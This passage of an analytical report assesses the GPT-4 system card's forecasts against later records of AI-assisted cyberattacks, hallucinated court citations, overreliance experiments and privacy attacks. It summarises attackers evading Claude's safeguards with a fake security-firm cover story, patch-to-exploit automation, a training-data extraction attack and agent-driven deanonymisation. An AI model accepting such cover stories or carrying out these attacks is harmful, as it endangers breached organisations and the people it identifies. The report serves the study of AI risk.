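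OODA Loop's *Microsoft and OpenAI Issue a Stark Report* (2024) quotes Microsoft's description of the activity as "incremental early moves", which is close to what a reader of the GPT-4 card would have expected. Microsoft already tracked the five groups, so the account did not depend on ChatGPT's records alone, though the two companies were hardly independent.

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report covered a more ambitious case, GTG-2002, which Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic AI attacked by autonomous AI platform* describes as human-directed. In mid-September, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in which people had handed much more of the work to AI. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes this activity to GTG-1002, a group the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state.

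According to Piscitello's *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign*, the group's operators assigned tasks to several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agents looked for vulnerabilities, exploited them, moved through networks, collected passwords and copied data. To get past Claude's safeguards, the operators posed as a security firm doing defensive tests. A summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, puts the number of targets at about 30 and Claude's share of the operation at 80 to 90%. Anthropic says the attackers got into some high-value targets, including major technology companies.

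The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and its meaning depends on what one counts. A model that scans a thousand addresses performs far more actions than a person who picks which company to attack, but the person's one decision may matter more. Anthropic also could not see any work the operators did outside its service, so the evidence of what Claude did is stronger than the evidence that the operators did little.

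### Recorded attacks in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks state and criminal hackers, published several reports on AI in 2026. The February report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), still described productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development.

In May, Google reported that criminals had used AI to build an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the flaw let attackers bypass two-factor authentication in a widely used administration tool. The criminals planned to attack many victims at once, but their own mistakes probably interfered. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* adds that its discovery may have prevented the attack. The vendor's patch confirms that the flaw was real.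 Google has high confidence that AI helped build the exploit, but this is its own judgement.

An attack in the second quarter of the year was more automated. The attacker broke into a company's cloud systems, then gave a coding chatbot a single prompt and a library of instructions. The resulting system scanned for weaknesses and collected thousands of logins in less than six hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention*. Google's Mandiant investigators traced the break-in. Because a person had written the prompt and the instructions, Google said in September that it had still not seen a fully autonomous attack.

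By then, one person could run an operation that had once needed a team. Researchers at the security company Acronis found a misconfigured server with more than 90,000 files from a single operator, who they believe is Taiwanese. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that the operator used 12 AI agents to write code, scan websites and attack hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The agents did not communicate with one another, so the operator coordinated them. Acronis says the attacks exposed medical and personal data at universities and emergency services.

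The operator's chat histories also show safeguards working. Commercial models helped to build the system but repeatedly refused to find or exploit vulnerabilities, so the operator turned to weaker models on rented hardware. GTG-1002 had used a cover story to get past Claude's safeguards, so refusals can slow an attacker down but are not reliable.

In another case from October, a hacker allegedly used AI agents to breach the websites of more than 100 companies. Researchers estimated the total cost at about $5,000, or less than $50 a company (Deccan Chronicle, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars*, 2026).

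Google announced on 16 November that it had found the first fully automated AI cyberattack, carried out by a system it named exploit_agent (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). When a software company publishes a patch, the system compares the code before and after, works out which flaw the patch fixes, writes an exploit and runs it against machines that have not installed the update. Google attributed the system to Russian speakers because of comments in the code. Data on the server suggested that the main targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

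The evidence for this "first" is weaker than the headlines suggest. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google gave no number of victims and did not establish that the stolen data on the server came from an exploit by the system. Someone could have taken the data by ordinary means and stored it there. The system also worked from flaws that vendors had already fixed, so it did not need to find new ones. Google's description of how the software operates is solid, but its evidence for a particular break-in is weaker.

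Google and Acronis sell security services, which gives them a reason to advertise threats. They also found these systems because an operator had left a server exposed, so their cases may overrepresent careless attackers. Governments have less reason to advertise a threat, and India's computer emergency response team has also issued a warning. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports the team's finding that AI-assisted attackers were abusing trusted business procedures to trigger payments. These cases do not include the intrusions that developers' own agents carried out during tests, which raise questions about control rather than misuse.

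### How quickly the models improved

In August 2025, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported, based on outside testing, that the model was still less able than a human professional to carry out a whole attack. That November, Anthropic wrote that its evaluations showed cyber capabilities doubling in six months.

Models have become much better at building exploits. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built eight working exploits on its own. This is a harder task than the one Fang and colleagues set, because the model had to work from the patch to an exploit. Anthropic thinks the shortage of people with this skill was the main limit on attacks on recently patched flaws, and says that limit has "largely fallen away". It notes that an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

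The UK AI Security Institute tests whole attacks on a practice network, where reaching the final goal takes 32 steps. It recorded a complete attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and in 6 of 10 in May. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, so the apparent doubling is weak evidence of progress during that month. It is more informative that any model could finish, because if every step succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of completing all 32 is s³², which is small unless s is close to 1.

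A model that gets 90% of steps right would finish the whole attack only about 3% of the time. Finishing 30% of the time requires about 96% reliability on each step, and finishing 60% of the time requires about 98%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so the steps aren't truly independent, but the large effect of small gains in reliability at each step shows why long attacks stayed out of reach for so long and then quickly became possible.

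OpenAI also assigned its models higher risk levels over the same period. Its policy sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, and in September it placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical". A company's judgements about its own products are weaker evidence of ability than an outside test, but a developer has little commercial reason to restrict a model without cause. The treatment of tools had also changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* describes file systems and package managers (programs that install other software) as letting a coding agent act autonomously.

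### How well the card prepared its readers

Reports of attackers using AI confirm OpenAI's claims about phishing and clerical help. Otto writes that, until the November report, Google's analysts had mainly described attackers using AI to write phishing messages and code and to summarise stolen data. Writing phishing messages and summarising stolen data both appear in the GPT-4 card in almost the same words.

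The forward claim had the right direction but a much smaller scale. Suppose a model takes over a share a of the human work in an attack. The same people can then carry out

1 / (1 − a)

times as many attacks, if their time is the only limit. If drafting messages is a tenth of the work and a model does all of it, the attackers can manage 11% more. If Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002 is right, they can manage between five and ten times as many. A reader who saw "certain steps" in March 2023 would have expected something like the first figure. The second came two and a half years later.

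The verdict on the forward claim is therefore "understated". This holds even though stronger models carried out the later attacks, because OpenAI described a trend across generations of models, which readers would naturally extend. OpenAI deserves some credit for mentioning improved security tools, because several of the 2026 attackers built on open-source programs for testing networks. But it did not indicate how fast the trend might move or suggest, in its discussion of cybersecurity, that a model might soon run most of an attack.

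The additional damage is harder to measure. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count does not show how many of these attackers used AI. Many AI-made exploits also don't work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most failed. OpenAI had named hallucination as a limit on GPT-4's usefulness to hackers, and that limit still applied to careless users of much better models. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* quotes Google as saying that current automated systems "trade stealth for velocity", which gives defenders some chance of noticing them.

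However, defenders have less time to react. In a 2020 analysis that Anthropic cites, 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. According to TechRadar, a campaign in August 2026 hit hundreds of organisations, starting four days after two flaws in print-server software became public, and the attacker probably used AI to build and test the exploits. A company that relied on the 2023 card would have trained its staff to recognise better phishing emails but would have had little reason to patch faster. By April 2026, Sandra Joyce of Google was calling faster patching urgent (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*).

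## Overreliance and false information: court records and experiments with users

Hallucination made chatbots less useful to careless hackers, but it also misled people who used them for ordinary work. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI warned that misplaced trust could lead users to miss mistakes and lose skills. It expected that users who found the model right about subjects they knew would trust it and stop checking it on subjects they didn't know. It therefore thought that overreliance "likely increases with model capability and reach", and that hallucinations could become more dangerous as models became more truthful.

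OpenAI also reported that GPT-4-launch scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding open-domain hallucinations, which are false claims about the world. It scored 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations, in which the model adds something that isn't in the text it was told to work from, such as a detail in a summary that the article never mentioned. OpenAI gave these gains without the underlying scores, so readers of the card could not tell how often GPT-4 still made things up.

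GPT-4 also tended to hedge its answers. OpenAI wrote that some of its early studies suggested this could make users less careful, because they came to trust the model's cautious manner.

### Invented cases in court

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. They had filed the brief on 1 March 2023, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the error came from an earlier model.

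*Moffatt v. Air Canada* concerned a customer, Jake Moffatt, who asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares in November 2022. It wrongly told him that passengers could claim the discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the answer had included a link to the correct policy. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this defence, finding that customers had no reason to check one part of a company's website against another, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The conversation predated ChatGPT's release, and the tribunal did not establish what kind of software the chatbot used, so the case is better evidence about customers' trust in chatbots than about language models.

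In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database held 129 cases around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

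People representing themselves account for about 60% of the American cases, but the number involving lawyers also rose quickly. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors from such cases. In 53%, the cited case did not exist, in 26% the filing misdescribed a real case, and in 20% it attributed a false quotation to a judge.

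A Louisiana case from May 2026 closely follows the behaviour OpenAI described. A lawyer had Claude write a brief, and a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. Despite these errors, the lawyer believed Claude's output was accurate. He asked Claude to correct the quotations and filed the result without reading it, as The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented the original rulings, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

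### What the count measures

The number of cases that enter the database in any period is roughly

C = F × a × h × d,

where F is the number of court filings, a is the share that people draft with AI, h is the chance that such a filing contains invented material, and d is the chance that a court notices, mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds the decision. Overreliance affects only h, which depends on both the model's error rate and how carefully people check its work. The count can therefore rise while h falls.

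AI use in legal work has grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. In Santa Clara County, California, hardly any of the 2022 complaints that the researchers examined seemed to have been written with AI, but over a third of those from 2026 did. The exact share is uncertain because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their estimates against filings with known hallucinations and filings from before ChatGPT. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

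Detection has probably improved as well, because judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, and people send cases to Charlotin. But he still misses many. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that courts overlook some hallucinations and leave others out of their decisions, and that most rulings come from state trial courts and never reach the usual databases. Counts also vary by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had marked 889 and Westlaw 797, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

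The count then began to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. Cases fell 19% between the first and third quarters, and the rate per AI-drafted filing fell by more than that if AI use kept growing and detection did not get worse.

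Late entries could reverse part of this decline. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. The November figures imply that about 1,630 relevant decisions existed by then, assuming that courts issued the second quarter's decisions at an even pace, so about one in ten was still missing from the database. Charlotin would need to add about 60 late cases for the third quarter to match the second.

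Charlotin told Robert that there aren't many cases, all things considered, and that hallucinations are not a major problem. The totals look small beside the 633,000 civil cases pending in American federal courts in 2025, but they exclude errors that courts didn't notice. The errors also burden judges and opponents, who have to search for cases that don't exist. The record bears out OpenAI's claim that trust would let mistakes go unnoticed, because people with a professional duty to prevent this error have repeatedly made it in many countries. OpenAI didn't estimate how common the error would be, so a modest total doesn't count against the claim.

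### Invented references in research

OpenAI also warned that hallucinations could degrade the overall quality of information and reduce people's trust in it. In a small example, Judge Castel attached one of the invented cases to his *Mata* opinion, and UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis both initially added its full text, with links from its citations to other fake cases. They removed it within days. Only one other court has cited the invented case since, in a decision about the dangers of such citations.

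Scientific publishers have been slower to correct errors. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They counted a reference as fabricated if they could not find its title in any of four large databases. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, the rate rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, and publishers had not responded in 98.4% of those cases. Topaz and his colleagues think language models are the likely cause but do not rule out others, such as increased activity by paper mills, which sell fake research.

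In a broader audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) examined 111 million references from four archives and estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 alone. This is more than one for every 800 references in the whole audit, compared with one in 24,000 in Topaz's. The true scale is uncertain because the two audits covered different collections, and Yin's figure is an estimate while Topaz's is a count of flagged references. Both audits found that the rate rose sharply once language models were in wide use.

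Topaz, who had studied AI for 15 years, became interested in the problem after an AI application he was using to polish one of his papers added a fake citation to it. He told CBS News that the citation passed several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed it (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*). Consultants have made similar mistakes. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) describes one at the accounting firm KPMG.

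OpenAI's warning about information quality has proved correct for scholarly references. OpenAI also warned that readers could come to trust published information less, but these audits don't measure that.

### Experiments on checking

Court records and audits mostly capture failures and contain little about people who used a model and caught its mistakes. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared both outcomes in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training session on how to use it.

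Some consultants did 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as proposing and marketing a new product. Those with the model completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality. Others used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend a strategy for a company. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed this problem so that GPT-4 would tend to give a wrong but convincing answer, which a careful reading of the interviews would expose. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got it right, compared with 70% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and training.

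Similar consultants therefore did better or worse with GPT-4 depending on whether the task suited it. Graders also gave higher marks to the written arguments of consultants who used GPT-4, even when their conclusions were wrong, which would have made the mistakes harder for a manager to notice. This fits OpenAI's concern about errors that sound convincing. However, the researchers chose the problem because GPT-4 would fail at it, so the 19-point average loss does not show how often consultants go wrong in normal work.

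Dell'Acqua had earlier tested whether people check a system less when it is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), he had 181 recruiters assess job applications with help from an algorithm, and varied its quality. Recruiters with the better algorithm put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than recruiters with a worse one. This is the reversal OpenAI predicted, but the algorithm was not a language model. The result also may not hold when the better system is far better.

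### Experiments on learning and skill

Researchers test how a model affects people's skills by letting them practise with it and then taking it away. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised mathematics with only their notes and textbooks. Others used either an ordinary chat version of GPT-4 or a tutor version instructed to give teacher-designed hints and not to give the answer.

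During practice, pupils with the ordinary version scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those with the tutor version scored 127% higher. In the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while those who had used the tutor version scored about the same as it. The pupils with the ordinary version did not think they had learned less, so they had little reason to change how they used it.

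Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In Anthropic's study *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, the programmers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

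Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants working. Those who handed the whole task to the assistant generally scored below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain ideas or asked about the code it had written scored 65% or more. The participants chose their own approach, so more capable or curious programmers may have asked better questions. Each pattern involved only a few people. The comparison between the two randomly assigned groups is stronger evidence, but the same-day quiz didn't measure what people would remember or relearn a month later.

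Other trials found a benefit. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, gave 194 physics students at Harvard one lesson with a specially designed AI tutor and another in a class with group exercises. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and usually in less time. The tutor took them through a problem one step at a time, using solutions the teachers had written in advance. This result, like that of the tutor version in Bastani's trial, suggests that a product's design matters more than whether it contains a language model.

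Results from outside the laboratory also vary by user. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite contests. The study is observational, so AI use may not have caused the slower improvement. People who were already losing interest may have turned to AI.

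There is less evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have. The best-known study concerns image-recognition software in colonoscopy. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that experienced doctors at four Polish centres, when working without the software, found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The mix of patients or the workload could have changed in the meantime, and the software was not a language model.

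*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this question remains open. Controlled trials can measure how people perform without AI, but only on a small scale. Usage data cover millions of people but don't show what they can still do without the model's help. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale.

OpenAI wrote that dependence "may hinder the development of new skills", and this has happened to people who let a general chatbot do the work they are supposed to be learning. Nobody has yet followed experienced users of language models for long enough, and tested them without the model, to find out whether they lose existing skills.

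### Whether fewer errors have led to less checking

OpenAI predicted that hallucinations could become more dangerous as models became more accurate. Testing this requires error rates from both 2023 and today. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites an early study in which GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of questions about federal court cases and Llama 2 on 88%. The questions were unusually demanding, so these rates do not describe everyday use.

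Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT's free model the same prompts, which asked for legal documents like those that had caused trouble in real courts. According to the underlying paper, *Who Checks the Citations* (2026), the share of citations that were hallucinated fell from about 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

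Even a low rate of false citations can produce many faulty documents, because each document may contain several citations. If errors occur independently, a document with ten citations has a 94% chance of containing at least one false citation at GPT-3.5's rate, 49% at GPT-5.1's and 12% at the rate of the best GPT-4o models. A user who checks two or three citations from GPT-5.1 will often find nothing wrong and may trust the rest.

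But greater accuracy can lead users to miss more errors overall only if they were checking carefully to begin with. Let h be the share of citations that are false and u the share that users leave unchecked, so that h × u is the rate of errors that users miss. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1, h fell to about 26% of its earlier value, so u would have had to grow almost fourfold for users to miss more errors per citation. Since u cannot exceed 100%, that is possible only if users of GPT-3.5 left fewer than about 26% of citations unchecked. But from mid-2024 to GPT-5.1, h rose fivefold for free users, so they would have missed more errors unless they checked far more citations.

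The problem may be largely solved for academic references in newer models. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarizes a *Nature* report on tests of 20 models from mid-2024 to late 2026, in which new models almost never invented a source. The analysis has not been peer-reviewed. Topaz commented that fabricated references in published papers had still increased since 2023, and that many people use older models.

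The remaining mistakes may be harder to catch. Anyone can look up a case to find out that it doesn't exist, but they have to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support an argument. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that a legal scholar has warned about such wider risks even as the number of recorded cases falls. Anthropic reported progress on a related error in 2023, saying that Claude 2.1 wrongly concluded that a document supported a claim three to four times less often than its predecessor did.

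Invented material spread through courts and journals as more people used the models, which bears out the claim that overreliance grows with reach. The claim that it grows with capability cannot be tested with these records. The total harm recorded in courts fell in 2026 while models improved, which counts against the most pessimistic reading, but users could be checking less and still causing less harm because the output contains fewer errors. Researchers could settle this by planting the same errors in the output of each year's best model and measuring how many its regular users notice.

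### Whether warnings work

OpenAI left much of the work of preventing overreliance to companies that built products on its models. It asked them to document their systems' limits, remind users to evaluate the output critically and avoid misleading claims. But according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin found that most of the main vendors overstated how well their tools avoided hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly. In tests cited by *Commit or Abstain* (2026), commercial legal research tools, some advertised as free of hallucinations, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

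General warnings also seem to have little effect. Boston Consulting Group reported that in its experiment, even consultants whom it had warned about wrong answers did not challenge GPT-4's output, and the trained group did worst. Publicity has not been enough to prevent errors either. Simon Willison, a software developer, had expected news of *Mata* to protect other lawyers from the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that expectation naive.

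Warnings attached to a particular answer have worked better. In a 2024 experiment with 404 people answering medical questions, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" made participants more accurate overall and less likely to accept the system's wrong answers, though it did not eliminate overreliance. This contradicts OpenAI's remark that hedging may build trust, at least over a single session. OpenAI also worried that users would pay less attention to such phrases over time, which a short experiment cannot test.

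In its announcement of Claude 2, Anthropic advised people not to use AI assistants where physical or mental health was involved. A trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford supports this caution. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where to seek care. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several, so excessive trust was only part of the problem.

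Tools that check the output may help more than asking users to be careful. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and the web and asked it to find errors they had planted in real legal briefs. It found all the non-existent cases and 84.0% of the misrepresented ones, but only 18.2% of the wrong page references. Free databases often lack the official page numbers, and many opinions are available only by subscription. People representing themselves, who account for most of the recorded cases, are therefore the least able to check what a chatbot gives them.

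## Privacy and discrimination: outside audits and regulators' findings

Privacy violations and discrimination can harm people who have never used a chatbot. For example, a stranger might paste someone's old forum posts into one, or an employer might use a model to score a job applicant's CV. The people affected seldom know what happened, so most of the evidence comes from researchers' tests and regulators' investigations.

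OpenAI's main privacy prediction in the GPT-4 card was that people could use the model, "when augmented with outside data", to try to identify private individuals. For example, GPT-4 could link a Rutgers University email address to a phone number with a New Jersey area code. OpenAI said it had trained the model to reject such requests and had removed personal information from the training data where feasible.

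Four different harms have since emerged as privacy problems. People can use a model to infer facts about someone from text, the model can repeat personal details from its training data word for word, the product around the model can leak what users type, and the model can make false statements about real people. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card clearly covered inference. It touched on training data by noting that its models might hold information about celebrities and others with a large presence on the public internet. It treated false statements only as part of hallucination, and it did not warn about leaks from the product.

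### Working out who wrote a text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), released seven months after GPT-4, was the first large test of whether models could infer personal facts from people's writing. The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles and recorded what the comments revealed about each user's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, relationship status and income. They then asked nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, to infer the same facts. On the 1,066 facts that the researchers were reasonably sure of, GPT-4's first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three was correct 95.2% of the time. The largest Llama 2 model scored 66% and the smallest 51%.

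An answer counted as correct if it matched the researchers' own judgement, which they never checked with the Reddit users. Easy questions also raised the overall score. About a quarter of the facts concerned sex, which a random guess would often get right, and GPT-4 scored 97.8% on those but only 62.5% on income. Its 86.2% on location is more impressive, because it could have named any place in the world. In one example, GPT-4 named Melbourne from a comment about waiting for a "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre. When the researchers used a commercial anonymisation tool to remove explicit references to places, its accuracy on location fell only to about 55%.

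OpenAI's and Meta's models refused none of these requests, and Anthropic's refused 2.8%. OpenAI's refusal training therefore left people free to collect facts that can lead to a stranger's name. This does not show that the training had failed, because asking for a stranger's age and city is different from asking for their name.

A few such facts narrow the search quickly. If N people live in a city and shares f₁, f₂ and f₃ of them have three independent characteristics, the number who have all three is

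N × f₁ × f₂ × f₃.

In a city of 5 million, about 60 people share a given sex (one half), exact age (about one in 80) and occupation (one in 500, for example). Identifying the right person takes outside data, as OpenAI wrote. It also takes correct guesses of sex, location, age and occupation. At GPT-4's accuracy on each, the chance that all four are right is about 47%, assuming that its errors are independent.

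By 2026, models could find the outside data themselves. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the profiles to AI agents that could search the web. The agents correctly named 226 people (67%) and wrongly named 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

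The researchers also tried the agents on people whose names really had been withheld. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI. Among 33 who had talked about their past research, the agents seem to have identified nine correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

The Hacker News result would not carry over to most anonymous accounts. As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, people who link to their LinkedIn page may not care much about anonymity, and everyone in the test had a public identity to find. Let π be the share of accounts whose owners can be found, r the share of those that the agents name correctly, and w the share of all accounts that they name wrongly. The proportion of names that are right is then

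πr / (πr + w).

In the test, π was 1, r was 0.67 and w was 0.074, which gives 90%. If only one account in ten belonged to someone who could be found, and the rate of wrong names stayed the same, the proportion of correct names would fall to about 47%. The rest would belong to the wrong people, who could be harassed for something they never wrote.

Easy profiles do not explain the whole result. In a separate test, the researchers used language models and an older statistical method to match the same Hacker News accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles. When 99% of the proposed matches were correct, the language models found 45.1% of the true matches and the older method found 0.1%.

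OpenAI correctly predicted that the technology could be used to identify people. It did not mention cost in the card, though cost may matter more than accuracy, since a skilled investigator could always do this work for one target. Staab and colleagues estimated that models needed a hundredth of the money and less than a hundredth of the time that people did. Nobody knows how often people have used models this way against real targets, because victims usually can't tell how a stalker found them.

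### Personal details in the training data

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a $200 attack that made GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, repeat more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word. Of the 15,000 outputs examined, 16.9% contained real personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers. In all, the outputs exposed details of dozens of people. An ordinary user who was not attacking the model would have been very unlikely to see such text.

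The usual test for memorised text, which prompts a model with the beginning of a passage, would have missed the problem. When Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages it had already reproduced under attack, it completed only 3.5% of them. A closely related model with less chatbot training completed 75%. The training that made ChatGPT conversational had hidden the memorised text without removing it. OpenAI likewise noted in the card that abilities remain latent in a model that refuses to use them.

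The result has two limits. Nasr and colleagues confirmed the passages by finding them in collections of public web pages, so the model was mostly repeating text that anyone could once have read. The attack also failed on every other commercial model they tried. For GPT-4, the verdict on training data is "not testable" with this evidence. For OpenAI's service as a whole, a reader of the card would have expected the models to know about celebrities but not to repeat a private person's email signature.

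### Leaks from the product around the model

On 20 March 2023, within a week of GPT-4's release, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later found that the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window. The details included names, email addresses, billing addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not the full numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached someone else.

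The leak came from ChatGPT's servers, not the language model. The servers kept user information in a temporary store and reused their connections to it. When a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it. Usually this caused an error, but sometimes the leftover data had the expected format and the server showed it to another user. A change OpenAI made at 1 a.m. that day had sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

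Other leaks began with users typing sensitive information into ChatGPT. *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reports that Samsung found three cases of its engineers doing this with company information for work, and banned such tools on company devices. Fortune (2023) lists Amazon among the companies that had warned staff against doing this, and notes that OpenAI used what people typed to train its models. The companies' fear was reasonable, given what Nasr and colleagues later found about memorised text, but neither report shows that ChatGPT repeated Samsung's information to anyone else.

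Private conversations became public in 2025. OpenAI had let users share a conversation through a link and choose to make it discoverable by search engines. Google indexed more than 4,500 of these conversations, some of them highly personal, even though users had to opt in and saw a notice that the chats could appear in search results (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI withdrew the option that August and called it a "short-lived experiment" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). According to Search Engine Land, OpenAI thought the risk of accidental oversharing outweighed the benefits and was working to get the indexed chats removed. Conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, appeared in Google's results later the same month.

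The verdict on product leaks is "missing". Any website can have the faults that cause them, but OpenAI's card covered the system around the model as well as the model itself, so leaks were within its scope. A routine fault can also expose much more in a chatbot, because people tell it things they would not type into most websites.

### False statements about real people

Hallucinations can also damage the reputation of someone who took no part in the conversation. In 2023, a journalist using ChatGPT received a false claim that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a court in Georgia ruled for the company in May 2025. The journalist had not believed the claim, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong.

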